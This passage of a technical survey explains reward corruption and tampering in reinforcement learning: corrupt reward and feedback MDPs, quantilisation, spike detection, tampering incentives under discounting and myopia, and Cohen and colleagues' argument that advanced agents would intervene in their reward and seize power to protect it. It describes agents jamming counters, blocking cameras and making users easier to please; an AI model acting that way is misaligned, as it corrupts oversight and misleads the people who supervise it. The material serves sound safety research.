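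That example depends on the two places giving the same readings. If they had disagreed, the robot couldn't have known which to believe. The general theorem therefore requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q readings are wrong, so the majority is always right. With one corrupt state, three such observing states are enough. If the agent can also reach every state from every other, some policy learns the entire true reward function in finite expected time. The CR agent's average regret then falls to zero.

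The finite time can still be very long. The proof assumes that the agent explores at random, which gives an upper bound of 4D × |A|²ᴰ × |S|³ steps, where D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the best route. For 25 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 330 billion steps. A real agent would explore much more efficiently than the proof requires, but the theorem makes no guarantee about speed.

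Everitt and colleagues use the condition to compare ways of teaching an agent:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption at all, because the agent can observe each state from just one place.
- In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent infers the reward by watching what a human does. The human's choice is informative mainly about states that are a few steps away, so there may be too few vantage points.
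- An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any state from many others.
- In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor occasionally gives a careful evaluation of a situation. The agent could receive it in a safe state, such as the laboratory.

Everitt and colleagues regard the last two as solutions to sensory corruption under reasonably realistic assumptions. For CIRL, they construct a counterexample with two states, s₁ and s₂, in which the agent may misperceive the human's actions in s₂. There it always sees the human trying to stay, but the human succeeds only half the time. The human may like s₂ and be bad at staying, or may be trying to leave for s₁ and succeeding half the time, with the agent misreading the attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations, and nothing the agent sees in s₁ helps to decide between them. An agent that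 considers misperception less likely will keep returning to s₂, and if the human prefers s₁, its regret is as high as possible. They note that such a counterexample is harder to construct for CIRL than for ordinary reinforcement learning, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

The majority vote works because the errors belong to places. It would fail against a supervisor who misjudges something consistently, since every vantage point would then give the same wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues accept that human errors of this kind need different assumptions. The personal assistant that gradually makes its user easier to please is an awkward case for the same reason. Once the user has changed, every later state is corrupt, and q is no longer small. (Uesato and colleagues later applied decoupling to actions instead of states.)

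### Quantilisation

When no second source of information is available, the agent can still avoid relying on a single state by quantilising, which means choosing at random among options that score well instead of taking the top-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) includes her example of what can go wrong without it, in which an agent is tasked with making money on the stock market and its goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

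The version for CRMDPs has a threshold δ. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. In an easy environment with at most q corrupt states out of |S|, the best threshold for the guarantee is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), and the long-run regret per step is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With 2,000 states, all risky and at most 2 of them corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. High rewards are common, so at least 64 states reach it. The agent therefore has at most about a 3% chance of picking a corrupt state, and otherwise earns at least 0.968 per step. Its regret is at most about 0.06. The two Bayesian agents have a worst-case regret of 0.9995.

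Lowering δ adds candidates, which makes the agent less likely to pick a corrupt one but may lead it to pick one with lower reward. The best δ balances these two losses.

Randomness helps here because corruption tends to occur in the states a maximiser would choose. It would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. The kind of randomness also matters. Many algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, such an agent spends nearly all its time there. A quantiliser chooses randomly among states, so the number of routes to a state doesn't affect how likely it is to be chosen.

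For environments where the agent can't stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues give a more general quantiliser that chooses among policies. These policies must earn their rewards in different states, since otherwise many of them could be getting their reward from the same corrupt state. The guarantee can be very weak, because an agent that is always travelling between good states spends little time in any of them. Everitt and colleagues describe this version as unsuitable for practical use.

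The experiment compared the simple quantiliser with two versions of Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles. One version takes a random action 10% of the time, and the other, softmax, chooses actions more often the higher their estimated value. The grid had one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. The empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward per step.

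| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 throughout, since it spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile.

The quantiliser does far better in most cases, but its results vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With four goal tiles, the standard deviation between runs was between 0.32 and 0.39, as one would expect if the agent reaches a goal tile in about four runs out of five and gets stuck on the corrupt tile in the rest.

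With one goal tile, only that tile and the corrupt tile reach any of the three thresholds, so by definition the agent should choose evenly between the two at every threshold and average about 0.45. The measured averages fall as low as 0.049, presumably because the agent in the experiment didn't choose evenly. The corresponding predictions for two and four goal tiles, 0.6 and 0.72, fit the data well. High rewards are much too rare on this grid to satisfy the easy-environment assumption, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to any of these runs.

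Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested Taylor's original version of quantilization, in which the agent imitates the best-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations. An agent that draws from the top tenth takes no action more than ten times as often as the demonstrators did, so its average hidden harm is at most ten times theirs. This guarantee holds only if the flawed reward never underrates behaviour by more than a fixed amount.

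Carey gave agents a misleading reward in simulated tasks of driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. In all three, agents that maximised the reward exploited it and did badly on the real task, while the quantilisers did better. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantiliser drawing from the top 1% did clearly better at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Quantilisation seems to be a reasonable protection against maximising a bad reward, but much of the benefit may come from staying close to what people do.

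### Corruption that shows up as spikes

Another way around the No Free Lunch theorem is to assume that the true reward varies smoothly, as Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) do in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. The designer supplies a distance between states, and the true rewards of two states never differ by more than that distance. Corrupt states stand out as spikes because each one breaks this rule more badly than any honest state does.

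Their algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule and removes the worst first until the remaining states all satisfy it. Under the assumptions, it finds exactly the corrupt states. It then replaces each false reward with the lowest value that the uncorrupted states allow.

One of their test grids has a goal tile worth 10 in one corner, with rewards falling to 6 at the far edges. Two other corners show 11 but are truly worth 6. The tiles at a distance of 1 from each of these corners show 7 and 6, so a reward of 11 there can't be right. Each corrupt corner conflicts with eight uncorrupted tiles, while each uncorrupted tile conflicts with at most the two corners. After the algorithm removes both corners, no conflicts remain. The neighbour worth 7 implies that the corner is worth at least 6, which happens to be its true value.

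Mancuso and colleagues trained agents on this grid with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. An agent that learned from the observed rewards went straight to a false corner and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection algorithm it collected 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000.

This approach provably finds an optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. That condition fails in a second grid, which has two more false tiles on the way to the goal. The agent still reached 64 there, but it took about 94,000 episodes, compared with 45,000 when trained on the true rewards.

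Unlike limited corruption, the spiky assumption requires neither a list of safe states nor a cap on the number of corrupt ones, and the agent needs only ordinary reward readings. But the designer has to know in advance how quickly the true reward can change from one state to another, which is demanding because nobody can observe that reward directly. The assumption also excludes the reversed world of the No Free Lunch proof without offering any way to detect it, since reversing smooth rewards produces rewards that are also smooth. The algorithm would also miss a supervisor whose standards slip gradually, because the ratings would rise slowly over a whole region of states without forming a spike.

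## The corrupt feedback MDP, component by component

Outside its decoupled variant, a corrupt reward MDP gives the agent one kind of information, a reward reading for the state it is in. Designers also teach agents by demonstrating a task or by scoring an action the agent proposes, and those channels can fail too. Kumar and colleagues built the CFMDP to cover them as well. Formally, it is a list of nine items:

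μ = (S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c)

Six of these come from the ordinary MDP and keep their meaning. The new ones are D, the set of possible feedback; K, the set of queries the agent can send; and c, the corruption function, which turns true feedback into observed feedback. The list does not include the feedback function δ, which produces the true feedback.

### Who fixes each part

| Part | What it is | Who fixes it |
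|---|---|---|
| S, A, p, f | states, actions, starting probabilities, transitions | environment designer, or simply the world |
| r, γ | the intended task, and how much later rewards count | environment designer |
| K, D | possible queries and possible feedback | on paper the environment designer, in practice whoever picks δ |
| c | the distortion between source and learner | environment designer in a simulation, nobody in the real world |
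| δ (outside the tuple) | the true feedback for each state and query | agent designer |

The tuple leaves out δ because the tuple describes a problem, and δ is part of an attempt to solve it. If δ were included, each change of teaching method would count as a change of problem. Two teams might have the same office, the same robot and the same goal of a tidy floor, but one rewards the robot for picking up cans while the other demonstrates how to do it. They face the same CFMDP with different choices of δ, and r gives a common score for both robots. Uesato and colleagues take this approach in their experiments, training agents with different feedback functions but judging every agent by its total true reward.

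Leaving δ out also affects the form of c. Everitt and colleagues remark that they could have defined a CRMDP without a corruption function, by listing a true and an observed reward for each state. That shortcut doesn't work for a CFMDP, because c has to give a result for every answer that any feedback function might produce. Written out, c takes a state, a query and a piece of feedback, and returns a piece of feedback:

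c : S × K × D → D

This function can't be defined without specifying the possible queries and answers, so K and D have to be in the tuple. Still, Uesato and colleagues speak of "choosing" them along with δ. One can think of K and D as the format of the channel, which the agent designer normally picks together with the feedback sent through it.

The discount factor γ in the tuple is part of the evaluation, and the agent designer can give the learning algorithm a different one. For instance, Uesato and colleagues train several agents with a discount of zero on tasks that they score over the whole episode.

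### One time step

At step t, the agent is in state Sₜ, and the following happens:

1. The agent chooses an action Aₜ and a query Kₜ.
2. The feedback function produces the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The environment moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, with probabilities given by f(· | Sₜ, Aₜ).
4. The corruption function produces the observed feedback, D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), which the agent receives along with the new state.

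The agent earns a true reward of r(Sₜ, Aₜ), which it never sees. Its choices can depend on all the states, actions, queries and observed feedback so far.

The formula for c uses the new state Sₜ₊₁, while the feedback concerns the old state Sₜ, so an action can distort the feedback on itself. For example, the can-collecting robot's counter reads too high when the robot shakes the bin. In standard reinforcement learning, the robot always asks for feedback on the action it is taking. If it shakes a steady bin, no can goes in, so the true feedback is 0. But the bin is rattling by the time the reading reaches the learner, and c adds 3 in that state, so the robot receives 3 for shaking.

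If Kumar and colleagues had made corruption depend on Sₜ instead, the same shake would have received the uncorrupted feedback of 0, because the bin was still steady when the robot chose to shake it. The extra 3 would have gone to the robot's next action. A learner that looks only one step ahead would then have no incentive to shake the bin, since its action can't change the state it is already in. Under the actual definition, even that learner can get higher feedback by shaking it. This definition also fits human feedback, since a user reads a flattering message before rating it.

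The definition allows almost any kind of distortion. A channel that works has c(s, k, d) = d. If an assistant has replaced its user's rating form with one that always returns 10, then c(s, k, d) = 10 in every state after the replacement. The rattling bin is an example of additive query-independent corruption, which adds an amount cₛ that depends only on the state:

c(s, k, d) = d + cₛ

Corruption can also depend on the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the observed feedback only for queries about that action. If c is unrestricted, the No Free Lunch theorem for CRMDPs also applies to CFMDPs, so every positive result about CFMDPs needs some restriction on c.

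### Rewards, demonstrations and advice as choices of δ and K

The robot with two battery levels can receive several kinds of feedback in the same model. Its battery is low, the discount factor is 0.5, and the right action is to recharge.

| Feedback | Query | Answer when the battery is low |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | an action | 1 for searching, 0 for recharging |
| Value advice | an action | 3.4 for searching, 4 for recharging |
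| Approval | an action | any two scores with recharging above searching |
| Demonstration | none needed | "recharge" |

For reward feedback, the designer sets K = A, D = ℝ (the real numbers) and δ = r. A learner that picked the action with the higher reward would wrongly choose to search, so it has to work out the later consequences itself.

Value advice keeps the same queries but sets δ to the action values q∗, which were 3.4 and 4 in the earlier calculation. The supervisor has already looked ahead, so the learner can pick the action with the higher value. Approval feedback requires less of the supervisor, who only has to score better actions above worse ones. In their experiments, Uesato and colleagues simulate a supervisor by subtracting each state's average from its estimated action values, which would give −0.3 and 0.3 for this robot.

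A demonstrator answers with an action, so D = A. K can consist of the single question "what would you do here?", since there is nothing else to ask.

The choice of feedback also determines how much harm a given fault does. Suppose a faulty channel adds 1 to every number. Both approval scores rise by 1, so recharging still scores higher. But if the demonstrator's answers are sent as numbers, with 0 for searching and 1 for recharging, the same fault turns every "search" into "recharge". (The demonstrations in Uesato and colleagues' experiments were sent as integers.) A designer who can't repair the channel may still be able to choose feedback that stays useful despite the fault.

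### An example with two actions

The smallest CFMDP that Uesato and colleagues study has two states, x⁰ and x¹, and two actions with the same names. Each action moves the agent to the state of the same name, regardless of its current state. The feedback is approval, which is 1 for action x⁰ and 0 for action x¹ in both states. The channel reports this feedback correctly in state x⁰ but adds 10 to it in state x¹.

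An agent has four possible combinations of action and query:

| Action taken | Query | True feedback | Next state | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁰ | x⁰ | 1 | x⁰ | 1 |
| x⁰ | x¹ | 0 | x⁰ | 0 |
| x¹ | x⁰ | 1 | x¹ | 11 |
| x¹ | x¹ | 0 | x¹ | 10 |

If the agent queries only the action it takes, it observes only the top and bottom rows, which give a 1 for the good action and a 10 for the bad one.

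Uesato and colleagues don't specify a true reward for this example, because accurate approval already identifies x⁰ as the right action. The simplest true reward consistent with that is r = 1 for x⁰ and r = 0 for x¹. The present state affects neither the true reward nor the next transition, so actions have no later consequences for the task, and approval and reward can be equal. An agent that always takes x¹ and asks about it then receives feedback of 10 at every step, while its true reward is 0.

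The approval function does not include the extra 10. It assigns x¹ a 0 because x¹ is useless for the task, and it would assign the same 0 if the channel were perfect.

### What changed from the corrupt reward MDP

In a CRMDP, the function Ṙ both measures the agent's performance and serves as the input to the channel. In a CFMDP, r measures performance and δ is the input to the channel, and different people can specify the two functions.

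The CFMDP also adds queries, which let the agent choose what to ask about. Even in the decoupled CRMDP, the environment picks which state the agent learns about. A query is usually an action in the current state, but a designer could also define the query set K to contain states or whole plans.

The corruption function covers less in a CFMDP than in the model of Everitt and colleagues, who represent the boat that circled in the lagoon by letting C raise the observed reward along the loop. In a CFMDP, the boat's high score would come from δ and count as a mistake by the agent designer. Kumar and colleagues rule out such mistakes by assuming accurate feedback.

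Accurate feedback must lead to the intended behaviour if the learner receives it undistorted, but it doesn't have to equal the true reward, as value advice and demonstrations illustrate. For approval, Uesato and colleagues require that an agent maximising expected approval at every step also maximises its expected discounted true reward. The tuple doesn't guarantee this, so whoever chooses δ must ensure it, which may be hard when the feedback comes from a human supervisor judging a long task.

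When transitions are deterministic, the older corrupt-reward MDP is a special case of the corrupt-feedback MDP. The query is the action taken, δ returns the true reward of the state that action leads to, and c applies that state's corruption. When transitions are random, the current state and action don't determine the next state, so δ can't return that next state's reward. The modeller then has to expand the state to include the previous state, and the feedback arrives one step late.

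### Is it just another MDP with a different reward?

A sceptic might say that the extra components of a CFMDP are unnecessary. The agent sees states, takes actions and receives numbers, and if we call those numbers the reward, we have an ordinary MDP.

As a description of the learner's experience, this is correct. Uesato and colleagues make the same observation: a standard algorithm effectively treats a CFMDP as an MDP whose reward is the observed feedback on the action taken,

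c(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ, δ(Sₜ, Aₜ))

In the two-action example, that MDP gives a reward of 1 for x⁰ and 10 for x¹. Its optimal policy is always to take x¹, and an algorithm that finds this policy has correctly optimized the feedback it received.

The rewriting leaves out r, the true reward. Consider another world with the same states, actions and transitions but with a perfect channel, in which x⁰ is truly worth 1 and x¹ is truly worth 10. An agent that asks about its own actions sees the same numbers in both worlds, so the sceptic has to write down the same MDP for both. Yet always taking x¹ is the best policy in the world with the perfect channel and the worst in the corrupt one. Whether the agent did its task depends on which world it was in, and the sceptic's MDP does not include that information. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that each CRMDP contains an "observed MDP", built from the observed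 rewards, which is not the one they want the agent to solve.

The rewriting also discards the queries, which could let an agent tell the honest world from the corrupt one by asking about actions it isn't taking. An agent that takes x⁰ and asks about x¹ reads 10 in the honest world and 0 in the corrupt one. The sceptic can restore the queries by treating each pair of action and query as a single action, which gives an ordinary MDP again. But the best pair in that MDP is to take x¹ and ask about x⁰, for a reading of 11, so an agent that maximised this reward would corrupt its channel and get a high reading for an action it didn't take.

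Queries can't always distinguish such worlds. If the approvals are reversed, so that x¹ gets 1 and x⁰ gets 0, and the channel subtracts each approval from 1 before it adds anything, all four rows of observed feedback stay the same, but x¹ becomes the right action. This is the construction from the proof of the No Free Lunch theorem, applied to a model with queries. It requires a channel that flips scores, which additive corruption rules out.

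The sceptic can always keep the ordinary MDP and add a separate function for judging the agent, but the result is already most of a CFMDP. The remaining disagreement is over whether there is one fixed measure of success to add, which is not the case in some rival models.

### How to measure tampering

In a simulation, the experimenter can read both the true and the observed feedback and measure the difference. The two differ somewhat even without tampering because the simulated physics is slightly noisy, so Uesato and colleagues count an episode as one with tampering only if true and observed feedback differ by more than 10 at any point. In their main task, 10 is the reward for the most valuable object, so the cutoff picks out distortions that are large compared with anything the agent could earn in one step without tampering.

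The cutoff is partly arbitrary, as any cutoff is. An agent that added 9 to its feedback at every step would never count as tampering, while one accidental knock would mark a whole episode as tampering. The two-action example has a discrepancy of exactly 10, just short of the cutoff, although Uesato and colleagues didn't intend the rule for that example.

Large discrepancies can also be accidental, so the experiments compare an agent with a baseline agent that receives the true rewards directly and gains nothing by disturbing the feedback mechanism. The baseline still crossed the cutoff in 6% of episodes in the main task, because it disrupted the mechanism in the course of its work. An agent that learns from the corruptible channel is suspect if it crosses the cutoff much more often. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who reviewed the work in his Alignment Newsletter, describes an agent at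 the baseline rate as tampering only "accidentally". That is a reasonable reading of the overall rate, but equal rates don't prove that the individual episodes have the same cause.

The comparison is harder to interpret when the feedback mechanism needs upkeep. Suppose the can counter drifts and counts every can twice unless the robot presses a reset button each evening. One robot never presses the button. Another jams a reliable counter so that it counts double. Each collects 5 cans and receives a reading of 10, for a discrepancy of 5. Most people would say that only the second robot has tampered. A third robot might skip the button because it has learned that doing so raises its readings, and it is unclear whether that is tampering.

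Nothing in the CFMDP supplies the principled distinction between tampering and neglect that Kumar and colleagues admit they lack. The corruption function depends on the state, and a double-counting counter is the same state however it came about. A baseline doesn't settle the matter either, because the answer depends on which baseline one picks:

- Next to a robot that stands still all day, the negligent robot looks normal, since the counter drifts for both of them.
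- Next to a conscientious robot that resets the counter every evening, neglect accounts for the entire discrepancy.
- A robot trained directly on true rewards has no use for the counter. Unless resetting it is part of the task, that robot has no reason to do so, and its neglect becomes part of the baseline.

The baseline used in the experiments is of the last kind, so it is suited to catching active interference but will tend to miss neglect. The distinction hardly matters to the learner, which gets a 10 in either case, but a designer could fix the drift with a better counter, whereas stopping the jamming might require changing the learning algorithm.

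The measure also requires somebody to specify the true feedback. When Kumar and colleagues announced their work online, one reader welcomed the general idea but was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is". Shah's review partly answers this concern by arguing that information about what counts as tampering has to come from somewhere, and that a human overseer is the natural source. He also thinks the overseer's job is fairly easy. If an assistant proposes to rewrite the file that stores its ratings, the overseer only has to notice that this doesn't help with being a good assistant, not that it would also corrupt the ratings. The approval function in the two-action example meets this standard, since it scores x¹ as useless without containing any information about the extra 10.

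This works best when the tampering plainly serves no other purpose. An assistant's recommendation can help its user and also make the user easier to please, and an overseer might sincerely approve of it just because it helps. The "true" feedback then favours the harmful action.

### What the model leaves out

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the formalism, one of which is that δ always receives the real state and the real query. If a human supervisor is watching a robot through a camera and the robot puts a box in front of the lens, she gives an honest score to a misleading picture. The modeller can still fit this into a CFMDP by defining the true feedback as the score she would have given with a clear view and letting c convert it into the score she actually gave. But c takes only the new state, the query and the clear-view score as inputs. Two scenes that deserve the same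 score may look quite different when the box partly hides them, so the state would have to include enough detail to work out her mistake. A simple rule such as "add a fixed amount" is unlikely to describe the result.

A CFMDP also has only one corruption function, c, which never changes. When a robot cuts the wire from its counter, it moves to a state in which the wire is cut, and c gives false readings there and in every later state until somebody repairs the wire. The model can therefore represent lasting damage, provided that the set of states, S, already includes a state for every way of damaging the channel. S can be as large as necessary in a proof, but this condition is hard to meet when modelling a particular product, because the most worrying forms of tampering may be ones that no designer has thought of.

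In a CFMDP, S is a bare set whose states aren't divided into parts such as a robot, a counter and a supervisor. The two-action example therefore doesn't show why x¹ adds 10, or which object one would have to protect to prevent it. Uesato and colleagues also generate small test CFMDPs by drawing each state's corruption at random, which the definition allows. Without further assumptions, an agent that knows the channel fails in one state can't infer anything about a very similar state. A designer who wants to find the weak point in a real system needs a more detailed model, such as a physical simulation or a causal diagram.

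The agent also cannot change its own program in this model, because the learning algorithm and its stored numbers are outside S. Suppose the can-collecting robot could overwrite its own table of estimates and gave shaking the bin a value of 1,000. Every reading from the counter could still be true, in which case the discrepancy measure would show no tampering.

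## Tampering incentives in ordinary learning algorithms

Ring and Orseau specified the goals of their delusion-box agents in advance, so they could determine whether an agent tampers by working out which action its goal recommends. According to Uesato and colleagues, most earlier work on tampering likewise assumes a utility function, which scores every outcome, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score. Ordinary machine learning systems usually contain no such function. Programmers write an update rule, and training with it produces a policy.

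It can be hard to tell from an update rule which function it maximises, if any. Many systems weight some errors more heavily than others, train on auxiliary tasks alongside the main one, or combine two learning processes that run at different speeds and optimise different objectives. Uesato and colleagues found two versions of one algorithm that learn from the same feedback and differ only in step size, yet usually come to prefer opposite actions. Someone who inferred each version's goal from the feedback alone would predict the same behaviour for both.

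They therefore treat a learning algorithm as a random process that generates a sequence of policies, and define its incentives as the behaviour those policies tend towards. An algorithm can have an incentive to tamper even if none of its policies has anything like a wish to do so.

### Two definitions of an incentive

One definition concerns the end of training. An algorithm produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on. It incentivises the policy π if, with probability 1,

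lim πₜ = π as t → ∞

The algorithm has aligned convergence incentives if this final policy is also approval-optimal, meaning that it achieves the highest possible expected approval in every state. Approval here means the true feedback δ, before any corruption.

The other definition concerns a single step of learning. Suppose the agent is in state s and its policy depends on adjustable numbers θ. Its expected approval in that state is

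R̄(θ) = E[δ(s, k)], with k drawn from π(· | s, θ)

Let θ̄ₜ₊₁ be the average value of the numbers after the next update, given their present value θₜ and the state s. The algorithm has aligned update incentives if, for every state and every time step,

R̄(θ̄ₜ₊₁) ≥ R̄(θₜ)

Any single update may make the policy worse by chance, so updates should be judged by their average effect on how well the policy meets the designer's standard.

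Neither property guarantees the other. An algorithm that never changes its policy has aligned update incentives, since approval never falls, but it keeps its initial policy even if that policy is wrong. Another algorithm might make a few bad updates early on and still reach the right policy.

Convergence to an optimal policy and steady policy improvement are familiar properties of learning algorithms when feedback is secure. When feedback is corrupted, an algorithm can keep both properties with respect to the feedback it observes but lose both with respect to the uncorrupted feedback δ.

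### What a standard learner optimises

A standard learner asks about the action it is taking. Under additive query-independent corruption, it therefore observes δ(s, a) + cₛ′ when it takes action a in state s and lands in state s′. Averaged over the possible next states, this is

δ(s, a) + Σₛ′ f(s′ | s, a) cₛ′

A learner with a discount factor of zero comes to prefer the action that maximises the sum of the true feedback and the expected corruption of the next state.

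The second term does no harm if it is the same for every action. This happens when the channel adds the same amount in every state, or when the agent's action doesn't affect the next state. A quantity that depends only on the current state, such as the baseline practitioners subtract to reduce noise, also leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. But the corruption depends on the next state, which the action influences, so it doesn't cancel.

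Corruption can also lower the observed reward. Suppose a supervisor is irritable in the basement and takes two points off every score she gives there. The can-collecting robot may then learn to avoid the basement even if most of the cans are there. No score is too high, so a designer who looks only for inflated scores would miss the problem.

Uesato and colleagues also work out how large a corruption has to be to mislead the learner. Let a∗ be the action with the highest true approval in state s, and let a′ be another action with different probabilities for the next state. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so at least one state s′ must be more likely after a′ than after a∗. Call the difference in probability D, and suppose the channel adds L in s′ and nothing anywhere else. By choosing a′, the learner gains D × L in expected corruption and loses the difference in approval. It therefore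 prefers a′ whenever

L > [δ(s, a∗) − δ(s, a′)] / D

For any two such actions, then, some corruption is large enough to make the learner choose the wrong one (their Proposition A1). Nothing in the learning algorithm rules out this choice, so any protection has to come from the channel or from limits on what the agent can do. The result doesn't show that any actual channel has a fault of that size.

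In the CFMDP with two actions, where x¹ leads to a state that adds 10, the approvals differ by 1 and D is 1, so any corruption above 1 is enough to make the learner prefer x¹. The learner observes 1 for x⁰ and 10 for x¹, and settles on x¹. If x¹ reached the corrupt state only 5% of the time and otherwise led to x⁰, the corruption would have to exceed 20. With a corruption of 10, the learner would observe 0.5 on average for x¹ and would correctly prefer x⁰.

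The same example shows a misaligned update. Take a policy-gradient learner that starts with equal preferences for the two actions and has a step size of 0.1. Half the time it takes x⁰, observes 1 and shifts each preference by 0.05 in favour of x⁰. The other half it takes x¹, observes 10 and shifts each preference by 0.5 in favour of x¹. The average update raises the preference for x¹ by 0.225 and lowers the preference for x⁰ by the same amount. This raises the probability of x¹ from 0.5 to about 0.61 and lowers expected approval from 0.5 to about 0.39. With a perfect channel, expected approval would have risen to about 0.51.

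Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning and policy gradients on this example 100 times each, with random starting estimates and approval as the feedback. Neither algorithm favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps in any run.

### What planning ahead adds

A learner with a discount factor above zero also counts corrupted rewards from later states. Suppose the robot's usual work gives a reward of 1 at every step. The robot could instead take five unrewarded steps down an empty corridor to its counter and jam it. It would then observe a reward of 10 for the jamming and for every step after that.

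Working forever is worth 1/(1 − γ). The trip to the counter is worth γ⁵ × 10/(1 − γ), because the first reward of 10 arrives five steps late. The trip is worth more when γ⁵ > 0.1, which means γ above about 0.63.

| Discount factor γ | Value of working | Value of the trip | Most unpaid steps for which a trip still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 59 | 21 |
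| 0.99 | 100 | 951 | 229 |

The last column shows how far away a tampering opportunity can be and still attract the learner. At γ = 0.99, a robot would score higher by its own measure if it gave up 229 steps of rewarded work to reach the counter. Designers choose high discount factors so that agents can carry out long tasks, but these also make distant tampering opportunities worth pursuing.

The incentive to tamper also depends on how long the effect lasts. If jamming the counter gave a single reading of 10 and the robot then went back to earning 1 a step, the trip would yield a higher discounted return only for γ above about 0.83.

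### Myopia as a partial remedy

A myopic learner, with γ = 0, would never set out for the counter, because the first step of the trip gives a reward of 0 and the usual work gives 1. But if its work takes the robot to the end of the corridor, it jams the counter, because that gives a reading of 10 instead of 1.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that myopia may be enough on its own if every opportunity to tamper is far from the path the best policy would follow. Whether this is true depends on the task, and it isn't true for a robot that empties its bin beside the counter several times a day.

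The protection from myopia also depends on how much a single action covers. If one action is a whole instruction, such as "go and check the counter", the trip and the jamming may both be part of it, and even a myopic learner would receive the 10 immediately. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems trained on approval to use large actions like these, since people find them easier to judge than individual motor movements. Myopia would then protect least in the systems where approval is most practical.

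Myopia also has a drawback, because a learner that ignores the future needs feedback that already takes the future into account. Uesato and colleagues therefore combine myopia with approval from a supervisor, who must think ahead for the learner.

### What the definitions leave out

Uesato and colleagues say that the analysis of convergence incentives leaves out exploration and generalisation. Both can make a real agent behave differently from what the theory predicts.

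A learner cannot learn from experience to prefer tampering that it has never tried. In the corridor example, suppose the robot has four actions and chooses one at random 10% of the time, so that it makes any particular random move with probability 1 in 40. To jam the counter by chance, it needs six particular random moves in a row, which happens about once in four billion attempts. Q-learning would find the counter given unlimited training, but training might stop long before that.

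Update incentives give the direction of learning but not its speed. In the two-action example, a learner that starts with a probability of 0.001 for x¹ still has misaligned incentives, but it takes x¹ so rarely that its average update towards tampering is about 250 times smaller than when the two actions are equally likely. A designer who starts from a well-behaved policy may therefore have some time to notice the problem.

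The definition of update incentives covers approval only in the state where the update takes place. This is sufficient for a table of values, where each entry changes separately, but a neural network generalises, so learning in one state also changes behaviour in others, including states the agent has never visited. A designer could block every form of tampering during training and still not know what the policy will do when an opportunity to tamper appears later. Uesato and colleagues leave this question open.

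Two recent experiments made exploration easy by giving agents an action that tampers directly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) used DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. All 80 agents that could tamper did so more than five times per episode, keeping their internal reward satisfied and leaving the task unsolved. In some settings, though, they used the tampering action less often than an agent choosing at random would have.

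*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar result with a different internal reward. All 20 agents solved the task when they had no action for resetting the reward mechanism, but only 4 of 20 did when they could reset it without penalty. Even so, late in training, the agents that could reset it did so on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for random choice.

The frequency of tampering is therefore a poor measure of the damage. If an occasional press is enough to keep the reward high, the agent has little reason to press more often or to learn the task. These small agents were given an action built for tampering, so the results provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would search for one.

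### The case that advanced agents would intervene

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in the provision of its reward. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using an imaginary magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

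The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera records. Both fit the data perfectly as long as nothing has come between the camera and the box. An agent that wants to know which is right can put a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will then equal the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

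The argument has six premises. Cohen gives the first five in the interview, and he and Hutter state the last in an article for The Decoder:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
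4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. An agent can gain enough power to secure its reward against interference.
6. Sufficiently advanced agents beat humans in direct competition.

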